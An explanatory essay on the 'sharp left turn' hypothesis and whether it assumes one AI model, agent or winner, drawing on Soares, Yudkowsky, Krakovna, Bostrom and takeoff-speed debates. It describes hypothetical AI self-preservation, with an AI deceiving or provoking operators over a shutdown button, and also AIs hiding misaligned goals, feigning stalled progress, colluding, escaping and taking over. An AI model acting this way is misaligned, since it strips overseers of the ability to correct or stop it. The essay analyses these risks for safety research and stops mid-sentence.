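# The sharp left turn and the assumption of a single AI system

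## What does the sharp left turn hypothesis claim?

The sharp left turn is a hypothesis about how people could lose control of advanced AI. Under this hypothesis, an AI system's abilities will at some point begin to work far outside the situations its developers trained it for, but the traits that made it safe and obedient will fail to carry over. Nate Soares named the hypothesis in June 2022 in *A central AI alignment problem*. At the time, he led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, had published much the same argument about ten days earlier in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*.

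### How training shapes an AI system

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which use a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers train the network rather than writing the rules it follows. They choose a measure of error, called the loss, and run gradient descent, which calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower the loss on a batch of examples. It then moves every weight a little in that direction and repeats with a new batch. In symbols, each step replaces the weights w with w − η∇L(w), where L is the loss, ∇L(w) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step.

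The loss usually depends only on the network's outputs, so two networks that give identical answers on every training example get the same loss, however different their inner workings. They may still behave differently in new situations. Generalization means performing or behaving as trained in situations unlike those seen in training, and distribution shift is the change from the training situations to the new ones. Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers or users intend.

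*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a thought experiment to show how ability can generalize without alignment. An agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, earning one point for reaching a door and nothing otherwise. It would have earned the same scores if the point were for reaching anything red. The developers then move the agent to mazes with blue doors and a few red objects that are not doors. It may head for the blue doors, as they hoped. It may instead navigate expertly to the red objects, in which case its navigation ability has generalized to the new mazes but its alignment has not.

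The distinction between outer and inner optimizers comes from the same paper. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible options for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent is the outer optimizer, since it searches through settings of the weights. The resulting network may be an optimizer too, for instance if it compares possible plans and picks the best by some standard of its own, and it is then called an inner optimizer. Developers write the outer objective, but the inner one is whatever gradient descent found that did well in training, and only the inner objective guides what the system does after training. Hubinger and colleagues did not claim that every network becomes an inner optimizer. Image classifiers, for example, generally perform no such search, and they considered the conditions that produce inner optimizers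 very poorly understood.

The sharp left turn would first destroy corrigibility, which is a system's readiness to accept correction and shutdown by its operators. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues required a corrigible system to tolerate attempts to alter it or switch it off, and preferably to help with them. It should not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and any new system it builds should also be corrigible.

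### Capability as an attractor

Soares guessed that some team will get an AI that generalizes well enough, and far enough beyond its training, to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. The AI probably won't need explicit training in its most skilled feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He predicted that its alignment will prove shallow at the same moment.

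Soares's explanation is that many different training tasks teach the same lessons. Proving a theorem and debugging a program, for example, both reward accurate and useful thinking. He compared the structure these tasks share to the laws of arithmetic, which hold for apples and for anything else one can count. He therefore pictured capability as an "attractor well", a basin into which a system slides from many different starting points. A system that reaches it can handle problems it wasn't trained on.

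But good thinking is useful for any goal. Soares calls the system's goal "a free parameter" of the well. Training gives the system some goal, but no comparably strong pull draws that goal towards what the developers wanted. In the maze, every improvement in navigation helps the agent equally whether it is seeking doors or red things.

The last part of the argument concerns the constraints that developers add to a system. A system that pursues almost any goal has an instrumental reason to stay switched on, meaning that survival helps it achieve that goal. Soares and colleagues had studied this in a small mathematical model in 2015. In their model, an agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent receives its normal score if nobody presses the button, and a fixed shutdown score if somebody presses it and the agent obeys.

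Suppose an agent scores 10 for behaving honestly, with a 50% chance that the programmers press the shutdown button. Deceiving them takes effort, so it scores only 9, but it cuts the chance of a press to 10%. If the agent scores 5 when shut down, deception has a higher expected value (0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 5 = 8.6) than honesty (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5). Raising the shutdown score to 12 gives the agent a reason to provoke the programmers into pressing the button. If provocation also scores 9 without a shutdown and raises the chance of a press to 90%, its expected value is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.7, against 11 for honesty. A shutdown score of 10 removes both incentives in this example, but Soares and colleagues knew of no scoring rule that met all their requirements, which included that the agent should build only successors that also obey shutdown.

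Weak systems cause no such trouble because they cannot plan to disable a button or talk someone out of pressing it. The incentive starts to matter once a system can act on it, which is why Soares expected the shift to general capability to break alignment that had held until then. The system's goals need not change for this to happen, because pursuing them produced the behaviour people wanted only under the old conditions.

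How much the toy model proves depends on how closely a trained network resembles an agent that consistently maximizes a score. One commenter on the post made this point with an analogy from physics. Mass and energy are the same thing at a deep level, but anyone who concluded before the industrial revolution that mastering energy would soon let people manufacture matter in bulk would have been wrong, because even a little matter takes an enormous amount of energy to make. Scientific skill and coherent pursuit of goals might likewise share one structure, and AI could still become superhuman at science long before it was coherent enough to fight its own shutdown. Another commenter doubted that alignment lacks an attractor. A learning system with conflicting values has to weigh them somehow, and this commenter expected the weighing to resemble human moral reasoning. Soares had no proof against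 either objection. He wrote that he was "flatly summarizing" his view instead of arguing for it, and the post is best read as a sketch of a mechanism.

### Why training corrects beliefs better than goals

The claim that goals are a free parameter is the step that most needs support, since gradient descent shapes both goals and beliefs. In the MIRI list, Yudkowsky gave a reason why gradient descent should do much worse with goals. "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions", he wrote. A network with a false picture of the world predicts badly, which raises its loss, and gradient descent corrects it. A goal that agrees with the loss on every training case but departs from it everywhere else doesn't raise the loss during training, so gradient descent doesn't correct it. Yudkowsky added that general intelligence has a fairly simple core, which an outer optimizer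 can find, and that alignment has no such core.

He thought corrigibility was especially fragile, and compared it to training a system to get one sum wrong. Suppose someone trains a system on arithmetic until it learns the general rules, and then wants it to answer 555 whenever it is given 222 + 222. Training may produce that answer on familiar problems, but on unfamiliar ones the system will probably follow the general rules instead.

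Yudkowsky argued that developers cannot safely train a system in dangerous situations, because a misaligned system capable of killing its operators would do so before they could correct it. They therefore have to train the system at a safe level of capability and rely on its alignment holding at a dangerous one, a distribution shift they cannot safely test beforehand.

A 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, extends the argument to what happens after training. A model might pick up a bad habit from its data, such as tending to begin the answer to any logarithm problem with the digit 2. If it later designs a suspension bridge that does badly in a simulated storm, it can trace the error to the logarithm and learn to distrust the habit. Flawed training might also leave a model with a wish to seem nice and to make people dependent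 on it where it can. The model may notice this wish, but no failure like the bridge's would show that the wish is a mistake, and the model can judge it only by the rest of its own values. A model could have a strong desire to hold the values its trainers intended, but the trainers would first have to instil that desire.

The essay goes further than Soares in claiming that training can select the wrong goal from the start, before any shift occurs, because graders may prefer an agreeable answer to a sincere one. But the argument also implies that people can correct a model's goals where the outside world does not, as long as they can see what the model is doing and retrain it. The asymmetry between beliefs and goals is most dangerous where oversight has ended or the model has learned to get around it.

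### The OpenMind example

Soares illustrated the hypothesis with a fictional developer, OpenMind, which trains AI systems in many video games and simulated environments. The team teaches them to pursue objectives that operators describe in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game as practice for shutdown, and to avoid strip-mining the landscape in *Minecraft* as practice in keeping their impact low. The systems answer moral dilemmas correctly, and the team trains them out of convincing themselves that bad situations are unlikely. All of this goes well, and the team decides that alignment was easy.

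Then one system makes the transition. Its training against wishful thinking holds, because a realistic view of danger helps with nearly any goal. But it stops accepting shutdown, and it now has reason to deceive the operators if deception is useful. For similar reasons, it loses its restraint about the landscape, and the team can no longer point it at a chosen objective. All the training had looked equally successful before the transition, but the only behaviours that lasted were those useful for almost any purpose, not just OpenMind's.

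Soares counted good answers to moral dilemmas as little evidence either way about how hard alignment is, since a system can learn to answer moral questions just as it learns to answer others. He expected AI systems to improve on many measures of alignment before the turn, giving people a false sense of security. He admitted that people who doubt the hypothesis may go on doubting it until too late, because he expected few further warnings. He wrote that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without a turn, though he could not specify the thresholds in advance. This makes the hypothesis hard to test, because good behaviour in a current model is equally consistent with alignment methods working and with the turn not having come yet.

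The example does not require an AI that rewrites its own code to become ever more intelligent. Soares clarified in a footnote that such recursive self-improvement could be one route to a sharp left turn, but that he meant something closer to the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Humans far outstrip other animals even though they cannot redesign their own brains.

### The hypothesis, claim by claim

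In August 2022 Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar and Mary Phuong, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, divided the hypothesis into parts that a reader can accept or reject separately:

- Claim 1: capabilities will generalize far, to many domains for which no one optimized the system.
- Claim 1a (optional): the system's various abilities will begin to generalize together, not one field after another.
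- Claim 1b (optional): the change will come as a discrete jump instead of a continuous rise.
- Claim 2: alignment techniques that worked before will fail during the transition.
- Claim 3: humans will be unable to prevent the transition or to align the system as it happens, either because they do not notice in time or because they notice and cannot make progress fast enough.

The optional claims make the danger greater, but the hypothesis does not depend on them. Someone who expects AI to improve smoothly disagrees with Claim 1b but can still accept the rest.

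For Claim 1, Krakovna and her co-authors looked for ways a system might learn outside gradient descent. It might write documents to itself and build on them later. Training might find a general learning method that replaces a collection of specialized tricks. Developers might give the system a memory, and its knowledge might then grow until it reached a critical point. Withholding a memory may not prevent this, since what the system writes can change the world and return to it as new input. Text such as an explanation of how to reason step by step might also let it do a week's worth of thinking with the computing power it once needed for a day's. Each of these would weaken alignment methods that adjust weights, because some of the system's learning would no longer come from those adjustments.

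The proposed reason for the abruptness in Claim 1b is a capability overhang. Many skills improve steadily, but the system can't make full use of them because it lacks one particular skill. When it gains that skill, the others become effective together. The missing skill could be situational awareness, which is a system's understanding that it is an AI and of how people train and deploy it. A system with this understanding can plan around those facts. The observable jump would then be sharp even though most of the underlying skills had grown gradually.

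Claim 2 had less support. Krakovna and her co-authors left its mechanisms for later work and cited Yudkowsky's arguments that alignment has no simple core and that corrigibility conflicts with goal-directed reasoning. They later described a plan that uses the instrumental argument in the developers' favor. A system that already has good goals and understands its own position has the same reason as any other to protect its goals, so it might stay aligned through the transition even if every technique its developers used stopped working. The system must have good goals before it gains situational awareness, since a system that gained awareness while it had bad goals might hide them. The plan also doesn't help if the goal only looked good in training, because the maze agent could protect its goal perfectly and still go to the red objects.

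Krakovna later judged the sharp left turn to be a special case of a broader account of AI risk that she had developed with colleagues at DeepMind. In that account, training produces a system with goals its designers did not intend, and the system seeks power as a means to those goals. This requires Claims 1 and 3, but not simultaneous or sudden generalization, or the strong form of Claim 2. It probably does require some alignment techniques to fail, such as those meant to detect deception. Evidence that progress will be gradual, or that alignment methods will weaken gradually, would therefore count against the more dramatic version of the hypothesis, but much of the risk would remain.

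### Generalization and power

Claims 1 and 2 are about how well a trained system's abilities and alignment generalize to conditions far from its training. Soares also made a claim about power, forecasting that "some team gets an AI" that "more-or-less singlehandedly threatens the entire world". The attractor argument doesn't support the word "singlehandedly". Whether one system could overpower everyone else depends on how far ahead it is and on what other developers, governments and AI systems can do about it. Claim 3 is the closest to this claim about power, but it is about humans failing to intervene and doesn't specify how many AI systems are involved.

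Some people had told Soares that a larger organization, such as a state, would already have a slightly weaker AI and would use it to stop any single system from taking control of the future. He responded by citing the abrupt lead that humans gained over other animals, and declined to argue further.

A system's alignment could fail exactly as he described while its rivals kept it contained. One system could also come to dominate the world while doing what its owners intended, which would be a seizure of power without a sharp left turn. The two claims also require different evidence. Researchers can study generalization by training a model, moving it into unfamiliar conditions and observing what happens to its skills and goals, but no experiment on a single model can show how large a lead its developer will have or how everyone else will respond.

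## Why is the hypothesis usually told about a single system?

In accounts of the sharp left turn, "one system" can mean one trained model (a single set of weights from one course of training), one agent (a decision-maker whose actions all serve the same goal), or one winner (an actor that no rival can resist). A story about an AI that escapes its developers and takes over the world usually combines all three, so it's easy to treat an argument for one as an argument for the others.

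A single model, a single agent and a single winner can be different things. A company may run a million copies of one model, each working for a different customer, and those copies are hardly one agent. Two models from rival companies might agree on a plan and act as one agent. A single winner could be a world government with no AI in charge.

### One system in Soares's own account

The post in which Soares named the hypothesis uses all three meanings within a few paragraphs. "Some team gets an AI" refers to one model. Soares treats what the AI "is optimizing for" as a free parameter, which assumes one agent, because a system whose parts pursue different ends has no single value for that parameter. The AI that "more-or-less singlehandedly threatens the entire world" is one winner.

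Other AI systems play almost no part in the story. OpenMind, the fictional developer, trains "a variety of AI systems, before one of them" makes the transition. The others then drop out of the story, neither helping that system nor warning anyone about it.

Soares answered the objection about a state's slightly weaker AI by pointing to humanity's lead over other animals, which he measured in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. He also listed the usual replies: natural selection was not a very intelligent optimizer, humans may not have been far above the evolutionary trend, and their advantage may have been culture, which nothing arising inside an existing culture could repeat. He didn't answer these replies, remarking that people who deny a hard problem are sure not to tackle it. That is a reason to study alignment, but it doesn't show that one AI would outperform a state's. Humanity's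 lead is also a precedent for a single winner only if the whole species counts as one actor, since aircraft came from many people sharing tools and knowledge.

In July 2022 Soares followed up with *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, which tests other researchers' proposals against the hypothesis. It describes the turn as happening to "your system", even when a proposal involves several systems. Eric Drexler, for example, had suggested dividing AI into separate services, each with a limited job and none with long-term goals. Soares replied that the services would either be too weak to matter or leave enough general intelligence in one of them to pose the whole alignment problem. He also expected undivided systems built by others to end the world before people using the services could save it. Unlike the first objection, which requires only one dangerous model,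 this one assumes that such a model could defeat everyone else.

Another proposal was to train a second AI to report what the first one knows, including any thoughts of deceiving its operators. Soares thought the second AI might stop understanding the first after a sharp left turn. If it still understood the first, it might have made a sharp left turn itself, and developers would then need a way to keep it honest. This argument applies the hypothesis to two models, neither of which controls the world. Soares did not discuss whether the two would have the same goals. A second AI with different goals might still have reason to expose the first.

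He also expected much of an AI's ability to come from outside gradient descent, as modern humans get much of theirs from culture and textbooks rather than from their genes. A single AI could accumulate knowledge this way by keeping notes. But human culture grew because many people learned from one another, so the comparison fits a population of AI systems at least as well.

Soares also had many developers in mind. When he considered an alliance of AI companies, he objected that it would have to act before people outside it ended the world, and that building an unaligned AI gets cheaper every year. So by "an AI" he means at least one dangerous AI, possibly several. If five developers each had an independent 10% chance of producing one, the chance of at least one appearing would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Having more developers makes a dangerous AI more likely to appear, but may also make it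 harder for that AI to overpower everyone else.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

The idea of a single winner is older than the hypothesis. Yudkowsky debated it with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in a series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of a live debate from 2011. "Foom" is their word for very rapid self-improvement, and they disagreed about whether it would happen inside one project or across an economy. Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he understood Yudkowsky to give it more than 10%.

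Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which secretly uses its tools to improve one another until it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing, in 1968. Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone how computers could help people build better computer tools, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

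He also wrote that a leader pulls further ahead when quality depends on a few crucial choices or when past wins make further wins easier, and that leads shrink when information leaks, competitors share standards, or competitors need each other's products. The earliest form of life seems to have eliminated every alternative, but the pioneers of farming and industry were much less dominant, which Hanson attributed mainly to easier copying. He estimated in 2011 that farming had spread about equally through farmers taking over territory and through neighbours copying them.

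Yudkowsky had two main reasons to expect a single system. One was that human abilities depend on many specialized parts of the brain working together, so he expected a general system rather than many narrow ones. He doubted that anyone could build an AI that matched people at biology research and nothing else, and compared such an AI to an economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs.

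The other reason was that AI systems would have difficulty sharing what they had learned. Two programs that see the same apple may form different internal concepts of it, and a change to one program's code won't fit another program with a different design. AI projects in 2008 mostly wrote their own code and learned from raw data. Improvements would therefore stay inside the system that made them and compound there. In 2011 Yudkowsky compared AI projects to species, which share genes only among their own members, and described his scenario as "a brain in a box in a basement".

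Developments since then have favoured Yudkowsky on generality. One language model can now write software, translate and discuss medicine, without a separate AI for each trade. His argument about sharing has held up less well, because most leading language models use versions of the same basic design, the transformer, and learn from overlapping collections of text. Developers can also train one model on another's output, which can copy a skill even if the two models' internal concepts are incompatible.

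The two also disagreed about whether a lead must end in domination. Yudkowsky thought that where technology advances smoothly, nobody dominates even if nobody shares. Where it advances more steeply, the leader dominates unless the competitors share what they find. Where it advances in sudden jumps, one further discovery can let its owner take over despite all the earlier sharing, and he thought AI was in this category. An unfriendly AI in that position might get 10 units of value from trading and 1,000 from taking over, so he expected it to take over. Hanson answered that any technology can become winner-take-all if people expect their rivals to treat it that way, and that he had yet to hear why AI was a special case.

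But Yudkowsky did not think people would be safe in Hanson's world either. If many AIs traded their improvements and advanced together, they could install insights in one another but not in biological brains, and a fast-thinking AI would have little reason to spend what felt to it like a year explaining an idea to a human. He compared humans in such an economy to "a country that no one can invest in". This argument applies whenever AI systems gain little from humans and don't care about them for their own sake, even if there are many models and no single winner.

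### Bostrom's singleton

The usual term for the single winner, "singleton", comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively controls the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a government. The entry on the term at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists global democracy and global totalitarianism as possible forms, since humanity would only have to behave roughly like a coherent agent.

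Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) added the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. He thought the chance of one project gaining it depended heavily on the speed of takeoff, and he wrote a separate chapter about worlds with many powerful AIs.

Bostrom treated gaining a decisive strategic advantage and using it as separate steps. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and may have been able to turn that lead into lasting dominance, but it did not create a singleton. Bostrom thought an AI would be more likely to use its lead, partly because human leaders have to worry about rivals within their own organization. An AI with one goal may have no internal rivals. Being a single agent therefore helps an AI turn a lead into dominance, but it must still gain the lead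 first.

### The single model in machine learning

Researchers' descriptions of training also favour the single-system picture. In its basic form, gradient descent adjusts one set of weights to reduce one loss. Hubinger and colleagues similarly described an outer optimizer that produces an inner one. The shutdown model that Soares and colleagues published in 2015 has one agent, its programmers and a button. A researcher who commented on Soares's post described an AI that chooses one plan using one world-model and one reward function.

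It makes sense to begin with a single system because a researcher can study how well it generalizes while holding everything except the test situation fixed. If two systems train together, the loss of each can depend on both sets of weights, giving L₁(w₁, w₂) and L₂(w₁, w₂). A step that reduces L₁ changes w₁, which also changes the problem that the second system is learning to solve. The two may settle into stable behaviour or keep adjusting to each other indefinitely. To study how well one of them generalizes, a researcher must then specify what the other is doing.

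This simplification is less helpful once a company deploys the model, because the company can start many copies from the same weights and give each its own instructions and memory. The formula for gradient descent doesn't determine whether these copies will act together. *Paths to singleton*, an essay on how AI might come to dominate the world, explicitly assumes that agents with the same utility function will coordinate well enough to count as one. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number for how much the agent wants it.

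The assumption that copies of a model form one agent is plausible if they all want the world to contain as many diamonds as possible, since each is content for another copy to make them. But identical weights do not guarantee identical utility functions. If training has given each copy a desire to keep its own server running, two copies want different outcomes whenever there is power for only one server. One successful training run therefore does not establish that the copies form one agent, because that depends on the goals they learned.

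### The single system in recent scenarios

The single-system picture is still common. Yudkowsky and Soares built the central scenario of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) around one model, Sable. SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes Sable as an advanced reasoning model that a company called Galvanic has just finished training. Sable performs better the more machines it runs on in parallel. Yudkowsky and Soares compared it to "200,000 brains sharing memories and what they learn", not to 200,000 people talking. Because the parallel processes share what they remember and learn, they form one agent. A video channel that retold the story dropped this feature, and AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the reasons as simplicity and similarity to current AIs.

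On the book's website, in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explained that they had chosen an especially slow and comprehensible scenario. They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and they considered a direct leap to superintelligence entirely plausible. Another answer, *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, describes Galvanic's decision to keep going despite the warning signs as, in a sense, the point of no return, and adds that it is too late once a superhumanly smart AI with alien preferences escapes. By this argument, one escaped AI is enough for disaster, but only if no human or other AI can contain it.

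Yudkowsky's argument does not rely on there being only one such AI. According to *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), he expects advanced AIs to reach agreements that give each at least as much as it could have gained by fighting. In the ideal case, they would read each other's code and adopt a shared utility function. They would then become a single agent, which would win if they were strong enough together. This argument depends on the AIs being able to make and keep such agreements, which is a separate question from whether their alignment fails.

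*AI 2027* (2025), a forecast in story form by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has many AI workers but few independent AI powers. Its leading American company, OpenBrain, runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3 to speed up its research. In the ending where the company keeps racing, a misaligned successor makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart. The danger comes first from a group of copies with common aims and then from two AI powers that cooperate. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that China could quite plausibly steal the weights of a leading American company's model. Two rivals would then be running the same model, so the dominance of a single model would not necessarily produce a single winner.

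The basement version also has defenders. *Foom and doom 1* keeps Yudkowsky's phrase and estimates that a future type of AI will need perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from its first impressive results to superintelligence, compared with the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*. A small team could do 30 person-years of work unnoticed, but millions would require an enormous workforce of humans or AIs.

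The number of powerful systems also affects what alignment work has to achieve. *Paths to singleton* suggests that if there is one winner, its values may be the only problem that matters. Developers would have a single attempt, and each month they spent on safety could let a less careful rival finish first. If many AIs have comparable power, institutions that keep rewarding cooperation may matter more. People could survive the failure of one model and learn from it before training the next, and a company that finished second might lose customers rather than all influence over the future. But there would be more systems to align, and competition could favour those that spent nothing on human welfare. Aligning the first few models would not guarantee that their successors were aligned.

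### Which claims need one system?

The hypothesis breaks down into the claims that Krakovna and her co-authors listed in 2022, plus Soares's separate claim about power. They differ in which kind of "one system" they need:

| Claim | One model? | One agent? | One winner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: capabilities generalize far | Yes, in Soares's argument | No | No |
| 1a: abilities generalize together | One model or a closely linked group | No | No |
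| 1b: the change is a jump | One model or a closely linked group | No | No |
| 2: alignment techniques fail | No | At least one | No |
| 3: humans cannot prevent or correct it | No | No | No |
| One AI "singlehandedly" threatens the world | No | Yes | Yes |

Soares argued for Claim 1 by describing a single learner that learns the same lessons from many different tasks. But the claim is only about how far abilities generalize, and a group of systems might achieve the same range in another way. The optional claims require that the abilities can be combined. If one missing skill is to make all the others effective, the system that gains it must be able to use the others, whether they are in its own weights or in another system it can call on.

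Soares's argument for Claim 2 requires an agent, because only something that pursues a goal has a reason to resist shutdown, but there can be more than one. Ten agents with different goals could each have that reason, and developers would then have ten alignment failures to deal with.

Claim 3 compares AI systems with the people trying to control them. A single AI could be too fast for its operators, and so could many AIs trading with one another, as Yudkowsky argued in 2008. The claim would be false if people could use other AIs to restore control in time, so it depends on how those systems behave as well as how many there are.

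Only the claim about power requires a single winner. That winner must be a single agent, though it could be a coalition of several models that had merged their goals. If a million copies of one model had incompatible goals, they could still take power from humans, but no copy would have done so alone, and they would then have to contend with each other.

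## Does the hypothesis depend on a sudden takeoff?

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Most accounts of the sharp left turn assume a very short takeoff, and many critics reject the hypothesis because they expect a long one. This objection weakens some parts of the hypothesis more than others. Krakovna and her co-authors listed the sudden jump as only an optional claim (1b), but the idea that one AI overpowers everyone else depends heavily on speed, because a slow takeoff gives rivals time to catch up.

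### Steps and steep slopes

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, set out the objection in *Continuity Assumptions* (2022). He compared two graphs that both look like a cliff from a distance. One is a true step, which jumps from 0 to 1. The other is very steep but continuous, such as f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−100x)), which passes through every value from 0.007 to 0.993 as x goes from −0.05 to 0.05.

Kulveit thought that many disagreements about AI safety come from people picturing different graphs. People who picture a step divide AI systems into weak ones, which can neither kill everyone nor help much with alignment, and strong ones, which could do both. On that view, researchers can learn little about strong systems by studying weak ones. If the graph is a steep slope instead, there will be systems in the middle. One might be slightly superhuman in some field but still bad at planning a takeover,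 and another might try clumsily to deceive its operators.

These middling systems would give developers more than one try, since people can survive the failure of an AI that is bad at taking over. Developers could also align a system about as capable as themselves and use it to help align the next one. Kulveit imagined a company that keeps testing a large model on "tripwires", tasks that measure how well it deceives people. If ability grows continuously, the model can't go from hopeless at deception to unstoppable in one training step, so the company has a chance to notice the score rising and stop training.

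The argument assumes, but doesn't show, that AI progress will be continuous. Kulveit suspected that people's intuitions on this came more from how they do mathematics than from observing the world. He also denied that continuity guarantees safety. Even if developers aligned every human-level system almost perfectly, people could still end up powerless in a world they no longer understood.

In a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, argued that AI progress would probably be continuous. He reasoned that when many people want to build something valuable, somebody usually builds a slightly worse version before anybody builds a very good one. An AI capable of overwhelming today's economy would therefore arrive in an economy that slightly weaker AIs had already changed. Christiano expected world output to double over a four-year period before it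 first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. Growth in his "slow" takeoff would be faster than any in history, but people would notice it before the fastest part began.

### Time, training effort and design

Progress can look smooth when plotted against one quantity and abrupt when plotted against another. Kulveit gave the example of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's programs for playing Go and other board games. Their improvement looks abrupt when plotted against time, but much less so when plotted against the amount of training, because a program can play millions of practice games in a few days. Likewise, a company that spends ten times as much on its next training run may improve its system suddenly even if ability rises smoothly with spending.

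Language models also seemed to show another kind of jump as they grew larger. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google listed "emergent abilities", tasks on which small models did no better than chance but larger ones succeeded. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring method. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model scores only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 70% of the time, independently of the others, will get the whole answer right about 3% of the time. At 90% per digit it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. Scoring each digit separately would show the steady improvement.

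But a person who needs the sum needs all ten digits to be right, so the model's usefulness jumps even if its skill improves gradually. Automation may work the same way. As long as a model makes occasional mistakes, someone has to check its work, and the work can't cost less than the checking. When the model becomes reliable enough to go unchecked, the cost of checking disappears almost at once.

Researchers have since moved from measuring performance on single tasks to combining results across many. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) uses a statistical model to put AI systems and benchmarks of different difficulty on one scale, which allows comparisons between systems that share no benchmarks. The debate has shifted from emergent abilities to how fast these combined measures are rising and whether that rate has changed.

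According to one commenter on Kulveit's post, Soares and Yudkowsky expect people to find some smooth curves in hindsight, but doubt that these will be the curves that matter most in practice, or that anyone can identify them beforehand. Kulveit replied that he also expected some jumps, mostly in quantities nobody cares about. As he understood the commenter, they disagreed more about jumps between one AI design and the next than about jumps during a single model's training. He saw no reason why progress through new designs would differ much from progress through training or scale.

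How much AI models appear to improve can depend on the measure. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. But on a general capability index, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good results, so it would not have shown up in the pretraining loss.

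### Danger on a smooth curve

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argued in the comments on *Continuity Assumptions* that AI abilities can grow smoothly and still cross important thresholds in a bad order. At one level of ability, an AI could kill everyone unless people had worked out how to control it. At another, the AI and its developers could do something that protects the world from other dangerous AIs. Byrnes understood Yudkowsky to be claiming that AI will reach the dangerous level before the protective one, and continuity gives no reason to think otherwise. People might also lose the ability to understand the inside of a model before it becomes dangerous.

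He made a similar point about the distribution shift between safe training and dangerous use, which exists no matter how gradually the system gained its abilities. Today's version might be only slightly more capable than yesterday's, but if it is the first that could succeed at a takeover, it would have an option that no earlier version had. Claim 2 could therefore still hold in a slow takeoff. This doesn't show that alignment will fail at that point, and intermediate systems would still give researchers evidence about whether it will.

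The evidence is more useful the longer people have to act on it. If capability doubles every d months, and a warning appears at level W and serious danger at level D, people have d × log₂(D/W) months to respond. If danger begins at eight times the warning level, capability must double three times to reach it. That takes almost 11 months if capability doubles every 3.6 months, but only three days if it doubles every day, even though growth is continuous in both cases.

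Byrnes pressed this point with an imaginary algorithm that takes an AI from the level of a preschool child to superintelligence in 24 hours. Kulveit thought continuity would help even then, because developers with sensible oversight could stop the training at about human level. An earlier, smaller disaster might have frightened them into adopting such oversight. Another commenter objected that a misaligned AI might pretend to have stopped improving, as some animals pretend to be injured or dead.

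Byrnes expected a year or two rather than 24 hours, but thought the extra time would make little difference, because the safety problems would have no easy solutions and competition would rule out a pause. Kulveit was more hopeful, suggesting that an AI might become alarmingly good at manipulating people before it became generally intelligent, and that limited AI services might already be earning enough to weaken the commercial case for going further. By this stage the two were arguing about how institutions behave under pressure, which cannot be settled by graphing AI capabilities.

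The dispute returned in 2025 with Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Clara Collier, editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, and the philosopher William MacAskill both objected in reviews that the book's case needs a fast takeoff. The objection is strong against the idea that humanity gets only one try, because in a slow takeoff developers would have many tries with systems too weak to defeat humanity. But there would still be a first system strong enough to do so, and the earlier tries would help with it only if their lessons carried over. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore don't need a fast takeoff if they can show that the lessons won't carry over, but they need much better evidence for that if the last of the weaker systems is almost as capable as the first dangerous one.

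### How speed produces a single winner

A faster takeoff makes the same lead in time worth more. The evaluation organization METR provides a convenient unit, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours. If a follower is on the same curve t months behind, the leader's horizon is 2^(t/3.6) times as long:

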